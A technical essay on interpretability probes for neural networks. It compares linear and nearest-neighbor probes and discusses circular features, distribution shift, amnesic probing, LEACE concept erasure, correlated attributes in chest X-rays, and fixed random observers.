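Some features of language models lie on curves. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, in order, around a circle. A linear probe can still name the day, so the curve alone is not a reason to prefer a nearest-neighbor probe. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the linear probe can use one weight vector pointing toward each day, and the correct day gets the highest score.

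A linear probe limited to the plane of the circle would have trouble with groups of days that are not adjacent. It could separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Of the 128 ways to assign two labels to seven days, a straight line can reproduce only 44, while a neighbor probe could reproduce all of them.

The neighbor probe's advantage on the circle of days may disappear on the full activation vector. Six dimensions are enough for a flat boundary to split seven points in any way, and the days probably differ in many directions outside the plane of the circle. Those other directions also affect the neighbor probe's distances, as does everything else in the sentence. To make use of the circle with a neighbor probe, a researcher would first have to find its plane and project the activations onto it.

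Both probes should predict the sine and cosine of the day's angle on a weekly circle, rather than an ordinary number. If Sunday is 1 and Saturday is 7, a query whose neighbors are split evenly between the two has an average neighbor label of 4, which is Wednesday.

Nobody seems to have compared the two probes on such circles. The closest test is an experiment by Hai and Li with artificial data, in which two classes lay on a curved surface with noise in every direction. Because the surface curves, the classes are closer in a straight line than along it, so a method that follows the surface should have an advantage. But wherever the theory predicted a gap of more than 0.02, the kernel and multilayer probes did no better than the linear one. Even a classifier given the exact shape of the surface only matched the linear probe, with an AUC of 0.934 against 0.933 in one case. The noise had destroyed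 the information that would have given the nonlinear methods an advantage. Curvature alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a nearest-neighbor probe.

The two probes become more alike when there are very few labels. With one stored example per class, a one-neighbor probe using Euclidean distance assigns each query to the closer of two points, so its boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights produces the same boundary, which is why the first row of the table has the same accuracy twice. As the number of examples grows, the linear probe becomes more accurate than the nearest-neighbor probe in this calculation. Features with tight clusters and few irrelevant directions would suit the nearest-neighbor probe better.

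Kantamneni and colleagues ran all five methods with 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, so they had the data to test this. But for small training sets, they report the performance of whichever method scored best on validation data. At the smallest sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score, so the choice between them was nearly arbitrary.

### When the test data differ from the training data

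Researchers often want to use a probe on texts unlike those it was trained on. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found that probes trained to detect a language model's errors on one dataset often fail on others. A linear probe for truthfulness can therefore score well on one set of questions without finding a general signal of truth.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on altered data for eight of their tasks. They translated some texts into other languages, changed the way names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two language tests. They compared only two methods, logistic regression and a sparse-autoencoder probe, because validation data from the original distribution could not show which method would work best on the altered texts. Logistic regression generally held up better. One number in the autoencoder's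 output identified "living room" with an AUC of 1.00 in English but only 0.64 in French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

A probe can also depend on an accidental feature of its training data. In a task that involved distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human writing, the ChatGPT texts ended in a period more often. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A nearest-neighbor probe on last-token activations would probably use the same shortcut, since activations for the same token tend to lie close together.

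Hai and Li created such a shortcut on purpose by correlating gender with whether a training sentence described a profession or a character trait. When the correlation was 0.8, a linear probe's AUC on test data without it fell from 0.699 to 0.615. A neighbor probe could lose even more if a sentence's topic affects distances more than gender does, because it would mostly copy the label that was common for that topic.

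None of these experiments included nearest neighbors, but simple algebra shows one way in which the probes should differ. Suppose that a change in the texts adds the same vector *v* to every activation. A linear probe's score then changes by *w* · *v* for every text. The ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC, although a fixed threshold might now assign every text to one class. For a neighbor probe, the squared distance from a query *h* to a stored example *r* becomes

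$$\lVert h + v - r\rVert^2 = \lVert h - r\rVert^2 + 2v\cdot h + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2v\cdot r$$

Only the last term changes the order of the neighbors. For every query, it favors stored examples that lie far in the direction of *v*. If *v* is long enough, all queries get nearly the same neighbors and the AUC drops to chance. This may be why MAE's neighbor probe gave all patches of blurred photographs the same label.

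Subtracting each set's average activation from the new and stored texts removes such a shift if the classes occur in the same proportions in both sets. It would not have fixed the "living room" detector, which did not respond to the French phrase at all. In that situation, a neighbor probe at least provides a warning that a linear score does not, because unusually large distances to all stored examples show that the new texts are unlike the stored ones.

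## What does each probe's success or failure show about the network?

Suppose a researcher runs both probes on the same layer, with the same photographs and the same rescaling. Each probe either scores clearly above chance or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Real scores are a matter of degree, but the four outcomes support different conclusions and need different follow-up tests.

| Outcome | What follows about the layer | Rival explanations | Tests that would separate them |
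|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | A weighted sum gives the label, and close examples tend to share it | Words or sources that recur in the test set; a correlated property | Split the data by word or source; test among examples that share the correlated property |
| Only linear succeeds | A weighted sum gives the label, but other differences dominate the distances | Too few stored examples; rescaling for the linear probe only | Whiten the features for both probes; enlarge the reference set |
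| Only neighbors succeed | Close examples share the label, but no flat boundary separates the classes | An unfinished linear fit; near-copies in the reference set | Standardize and fit until the loss stops falling; remove near-copies |
| Both fail | Very little | Irrelevant dimensions combined with scattered clusters; too few labels; poor pooling; no information | Try a multilayer probe, more labels and other positions; predict the label from the raw input |

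When both probes succeed, the results are not independent evidence, because both can benefit from the same near-copies or recurring patients. Success with the nearest-neighbor probe also describes only local structure. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) studied Image GPT, an image generator trained without labels. The regions where its vectors lie most densely did not match the ImageNet categories, but in the middle layers an image's nearest neighbors still tended to belong to its own class.

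MAE is the typical case in which a linear probe succeeds but a nearest-neighbor probe fails. The quickest way to investigate the failure is to whiten the features and rerun the nearest-neighbor probe. If its score approaches the linear probe's, a few high-variance directions were the problem. If its score stays low, the layer probably has many irrelevant directions, and more stored examples or a learned map may help.

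When only the nearest-neighbor probe succeeds, an incomplete linear fit is the first explanation to check, as it was for the small medical images. If the gap remains after the linear probe is fully fitted and near-copies are removed, the classes probably form scattered clusters or curved regions, and a multilayer probe should succeed too.

A nonlinear probe can also succeed by rebuilding a property that was already subtracted from the features. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. The paper removes everything in the features that a linear regression can predict from chemical composition, then tries to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression explains none of the variance, as intended, but an ensemble of decision trees explains 68–95% of it by using nonlinear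 traces that the subtraction left behind. The paper calls this inflation and recommends linear probes. The information the trees use is really in the features, but it would be a mistake to credit it to anything other than composition. A neighbor probe could rebuild the mass in the same way.

If both probes fail, training a separate model to predict the label from the raw input is a useful check, which Belinkov lists among the ways to estimate an upper bound. If that model also fails, the labels may be noisy or unpredictable, and the probes' failure is not evidence about the network. Running both probes on a property that the layer almost certainly encodes also helps rule out a simple error in the procedure.

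### Why failure is weak evidence of absence

Low accuracy from either probe does not show that a property is missing from the layer or unusable, though Belinkov notes that researchers often interpret it that way. A linear probe can fail because the right rule is not linear, in which case more photographs will not help. A neighbor probe is not limited to linear rules, and it fails because it has too few examples for the distances it uses.

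Learning curves can help show whether a probe failed because of the kind of function it can fit or because it had too little data. If a linear probe's training and test errors have converged at a high level, the problem is probably that it can only fit linear functions. If a nearest-neighbor probe's error is still falling as examples are added, its reference set is too small. But an error that looks flat is only weak evidence that the set is large enough, because the error can fall extremely slowly in high dimensions.

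A linear probe can miss most of the information that a network uses. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small multilayer network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the hidden states that the output network reads got about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the probe did find some of the information.

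### The argument from the next layer

Many researchers consider linear readability especially meaningful because a typical layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. If a linear probe with weights *w* can read "dog" from layer 6, a single unit in layer 7 could compute the same score with the same weights. According to this argument, a linear probe finds information that the network can easily use, while a more complex probe may find information that the network could never extract.

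The argument shows only that the next layer could compute the score; the layer's weights may not use that direction. Many transformers also normalize each vector before the first matrix, which divides different vectors by different numbers. This can change what a linear probe reads, so the argument applies exactly only if the probe receives the normalized vectors.

Attention complicates the argument further. In its basic form, the output at position *i* is

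$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_j / \sqrt{m}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_l / \sqrt{m}\right)}$$

where the *W*s are learned matrices and *m* is the length of the compared vectors. The network compares two vectors by their dot product, turns the results into weights, and averages. If labels took the place of *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>h<sub>j</sub>*, this would be a similarity-weighted neighbor vote. Comparing stored vectors is therefore not foreign to transformers.

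Attention applies *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* before comparing tokens, and these matrices can shrink a dominant but irrelevant dimension to zero. Attention also searches only the tokens of the current text, while a neighbor probe searches a reference set of labelled examples. A neighbor probe on the raw hidden states can therefore fail on a layer where attention easily finds the relevant tokens. The probe closest to attention would be a neighbor search after applying the network's own *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>*.

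A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the next block can't use a label, because the block's nonlinear steps can extract labels that the probe can't. A transformer block normally contains a small multilayer network. Two of its hidden units are enough to separate the XOR clusters, since max(0, *x* + *y*) + max(0, −*x* − *y*) is 2 at one pair of opposite corners and 0 at the other. Linear readability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the next block to use a label.

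### A theory of linear readouts

Saurez and colleagues offer an explanation of why linear probes work so often on transformers. A transformer applies fixed matrices to its hidden vectors in two places. In attention, the product *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>* determines what one position passes to another, and at the output, the unembedding matrix turns the last vector into scores for the next token. Their theorem states that if the network reads a feature through such a matrix, the relevant part of every hidden vector lies in the same subspace in all contexts.

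If the network reads a feature as *w* · *h*, only the component of *h* along *w* affects the result, and *w* is the same in every context. So if the network reads the country this way, the hidden states for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" must differ from those for other countries along the same direction.

The theorem covers only features that some fixed weighted sum can recover. It doesn't predict which features those are, and it doesn't apply to anything that the multilayer part of a block reads. The division experiment is consistent with this limit. The linear probe succeeded in exactly the runs where the model happened to arrange numbers around a circle. The nonlinear output allowed this linear arrangement but didn't require it.

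Saurez and colleagues also argue that the vector for a word like "France" provides the direction for its feature. On four datasets with Llama-3-8B, the vector for a class name was closer in angle to its own class's examples than to others in 86–98% of attention heads. They use this to build a probe that needs no training. It subtracts the mean of the class-name vectors, scales them to unit length, and picks the class with the largest dot product. This makes it both a linear probe and a cosine nearest-neighbor probe with one stored example per class. Its success shows that the classes lie in roughly the right directions, but not that the network uses those directions.

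### Readable information that the network may not use

A probe is trained separately from the network and never affects its output, so even perfect accuracy does not show whether the network uses the property being predicted. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which every example used to train the network had the same value of a grammatical property. The property could not help with the task, but a probe could still predict it from the trained network's features.

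In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden vectors. They fit a linear probe for the property, project out the directions the probe uses, and repeat with new probes until accuracy is within a percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

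Removing directions can do damage whatever they encode, so the experiment includes a control that removes the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 numbers per word, when the words are visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT named 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
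|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing either set of part-of-speech tags clearly did more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, with accuracy about 25 points higher than always guessing the most common label, but removing them did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing than its size suggests, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 also destroyed nearly everything.

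Elazar and colleagues also retrained the output layer with the true value of the removed property as an added input. With the 12 tags, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so losing the tags could account for the damage. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the removal had also destroyed other information.

The effect depends heavily on the kind of word. When the target word was hidden from BERT, removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT's predictions changed from words such as "and" and "of" to "rotate" and "say". Removing information about phrase boundaries also had a slight effect in this version, and a larger one at some middle layers than at the last layer. A finding that the network doesn't use a property therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

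### Deleting one direction

Many researchers use a simpler test. They fit one linear probe, delete its direction *w* (scaled to unit length) from every vector, and run the rest of the network:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that trying to delete a property from a hidden layer usually leaves it in place, so the network's accuracy afterwards doesn't establish whether the network needed the property. In a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, a probe was 100% accurate before the attempted deletion, and so was a new probe fitted afterwards. In a Mamba network, which updates a running state instead of using attention, probe accuracy on whether the input so far had an odd number of ones went from 98.7% to 98.8%.

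Deleting the coordinate a probe uses may not remove the information from the layer. Suppose the layer stores a binary label *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if it reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither result shows what the network does without *y*, because the layer still contains it.

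A new classifier can often recover a property after a single projection, so *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced the repeated projection that amnesic probing uses. Redundancy is plausible in wide layers, since Doimo found that the last hidden layers of sufficiently wide image networks contain groups of neurons that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise.

Jiang deleted directions repeatedly, refitting the probe each time, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. On two tasks, odd-or-even counting and combining permutations, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole subspace removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces removed at most 4%. Deleting only one direction would have wrongly suggested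 that the networks hardly used these representations.

The stronger test also has limits. On the bracket task, probes still beat chance after the procedure deleted 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random dimensions was already very harmful. In larger pretrained models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so the property was still partly readable in the other 12. In one run of the odd-or-even task, no linear probe could read the answer after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task.

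Fitting the probe on standardized features can also cause problems. Converting its weights back to the original scale means dividing each one by its feature's standard deviation, which gives nearly constant features very large weights. Deleting the resulting direction may then remove almost nothing that varies between inputs.

The layer where a probe works best is not necessarily the most important one. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned on brackets, the probe scored highest at layer 11 (98.8%), but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Because this comparison uses single directions, it measures how fragile each layer is, not where the network depends on the property.

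A nearest-neighbor probe doesn't identify a direction that researchers could delete from the hidden vectors to test whether the network uses the information. Replacing a vector with that of a stored example from another class would change the label, but also everything else that differs between the two inputs. Researchers therefore rely mostly on linear methods for these tests, even when they found the information with a nearest-neighbor probe.

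### Erasing all linearly readable information

Repeated projection can remove hundreds of directions, most of them unnecessarily. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, so the linearly usable information is zero when the class means are equal.

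One half of the proof shows that, for a convex loss, no linear probe can beat the best constant if the classes have the same mean vector. Because the loss is convex, replacing each photograph's score with the average score of its class can't raise the average loss. Classes with the same mean vector also have the same average score, so this replacement turns the probe's output into a constant.

To make the means equal while changing the features as little as possible, LEACE whitens the features, removes the directions in which the class means differ, and reverses the whitening:

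$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here *P* projects onto the whitened differences between class means. With two classes, this removes a single direction. Because the method uses the difference in means, it works where deleting a probe's direction failed. In the example with two copies of *y*, the means differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction removes both copies.

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with LEACE. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, they had to remove only 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for repeated projection. The two methods also gave different results for where the tags mattered most. LEACE did the most damage at layer 11 and repeated projection at layer 6, perhaps because repeated projection removed so much else.

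They also erased the part-of-speech tags from the input to every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces had no effect. This suggests that the model relies on linearly readable parts of speech. For Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits from guessing tokens by their frequency alone, so the erasure must have disrupted more than the parts of speech.

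### What neighbors can read after erasure

Two classes can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose a layer has two tight clusters of cats at (−1, −3) and (−1, 3), and two of dogs at (1, −1) and (1, 1), all of equal size. The first coordinate separates the animals perfectly, so both probes succeed. The class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero. This makes the means equal but leaves the cats at ±3 and the dogs at ±1 on the second coordinate.

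The cats are now at (0, −3) and (0, 3), and the dogs at (0, −1) and (0, 1). Both means are at the origin, so logistic regression gives every photograph a probability of 0.5. A one-neighbor probe still gets every photograph right, because each cluster is at least 2 away from any cluster of the other animal. As with the XOR clusters, a flat boundary could classify 75% of the photographs correctly, but logistic regression doesn't find such a boundary.

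The neighbor probe doesn't always keep its advantage after erasure. If each class is a single bell-shaped cloud and the two clouds have the same shape, making their means equal makes the distributions identical, and every probe drops to chance. A neighbor score after erasure therefore measures how much the classes differ in something other than their means. Comparing it with the score before erasure would be an easy way to show how much the neighbor probe depended on linearly readable information.

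*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested word vectors from which others had removed a "gender direction", based on differences such as "he" minus "she". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and sorted their altered vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A word's neighbors also still reflected its original association. The correlation between a word's original bias and its number of male-associated neighbors fell only from 0.741 to 0.686.

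The boundary between two such clusters is the flat surface halfway between their centers, so a linear probe could also have separated these words with 92.5% accuracy. As in Jiang's experiments, removing the gender direction had not removed the linear information. The result is therefore not evidence that linear removal leaves nonlinear traces, though it is often taken that way.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) comes closer to the case in the example. It removes the difference between class means in one step, which protects against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of projection. The single step also changes the nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words less, which helps preserve other information but may also preserve whatever the neighbors revealed about gender. None of these experiments included a neighbor probe after LEACE itself.

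Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to block nonlinear probes as well. They train a network to rewrite the features so that the new features are statistically independent of gender, but a second network can still rebuild the originals from the new features and the gender. On BERT's vectors for short biographies, gender prediction fell to about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time. Their guarantee requires perfect independence and reconstruction, which training may not achieve. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, since features could in principle contain the label in encrypted form.

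### Correlated properties

Either probe may be reading a different property from the one the researcher intended. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. A probe for tubes can score well just by recognizing the collapsed lung. Let β be the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those with a tube, minus the share among those without. Knowing only the diagnosis gives an AUC for tubes of

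$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

If the shares are 80% and 20%, this is 0.80. A tube probe with an AUC of 0.80 might therefore detect only collapsed lungs. A higher AUC would show that the features contain further information about tubes, but a lower one wouldn't rule that out.

A more direct test is to score the probe separately on patients with and without a collapsed lung. A probe that reads only the diagnosis has an AUC of 0.5 in each group. For a neighbor probe, the researcher can also restrict the reference set to patients with the query's diagnosis, so that the probe can detect the tube only if the distances reflect it.

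Correlation creates a problem for erasure as well. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, patients with and without tubes have the same mean vector. Call the two means *m*<sub>1</sub> for a collapsed lung and *m*<sub>0</sub> for none. Over all patients, the means with and without a tube then differ by

$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

LEACE makes this difference zero. Unless β is zero, *m*<sub>1</sub> must then equal *m*<sub>0</sub>, so no linear probe can read the diagnosis. So if a method equalizes the means over all patients, as LEACE does, but keeps the diagnosis linearly readable, it must leave tubes linearly readable within at least one diagnosis.

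He and colleagues found this in practice. After LEACE, an attack on the X-ray features as a whole did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, but tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis. They also found such leftover information in all four image networks they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. Their own variant of LEACE avoids the conflict by equalizing the means within each diagnosis instead. It preserved most of the linear information about the diagnosis that LEACE had removed, although anyone who knows the diagnosis can still use it to guess who has a tube. Correlation also limits amnesic probing. Removing part-of-speech information removes whatever correlates with it too, so a drop in the network's performance doesn't prove that the network used part of speech itself.

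### Observers that are never fitted

A probe that is never fitted can't learn a shortcut. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) draw 256 random directions *a* before training starts and keep them fixed. As the network trains, they record *a* · *h* for each input and measure how strongly these values are related to a property. Any change in the relationship must come from the network, whereas a refitted linear probe changes along with the features.

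A stricter version also removes from both *a* and *h* everything the network's final layer uses. The remaining number can't affect the network's prediction, so if it is related to the property, the layer contains information that the network's output doesn't depend on.

They used this method to track difficulty, meaning the finished network's error on each input. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the share of variation in difficulty that a single random direction could predict rose from 2.8% to 6.4% during training. The relationship also strengthened in a network that fills in missing parts of images, but barely changed in an image classifier. Linear probes fitted to the same features sometimes showed a different trend.

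A property can be easy to read even when these percentages are small. If a layer has 128 features with equal variance in every direction and one direction determines the property exactly, a fitted linear probe can read it perfectly, but a random direction has an average squared correlation with it of 1/128, or 0.8%. If the property's direction has much more variance than the others, the correlation is much higher. A fixed observer's result therefore depends on the scale of the features, as a neighbor probe's does, and the measured increase could occur because difficulty came to be encoded in higher-variance directions, not because the layer gained new information. The method is better suited to tracking one network through training than to deciding whether a layer contains a property.
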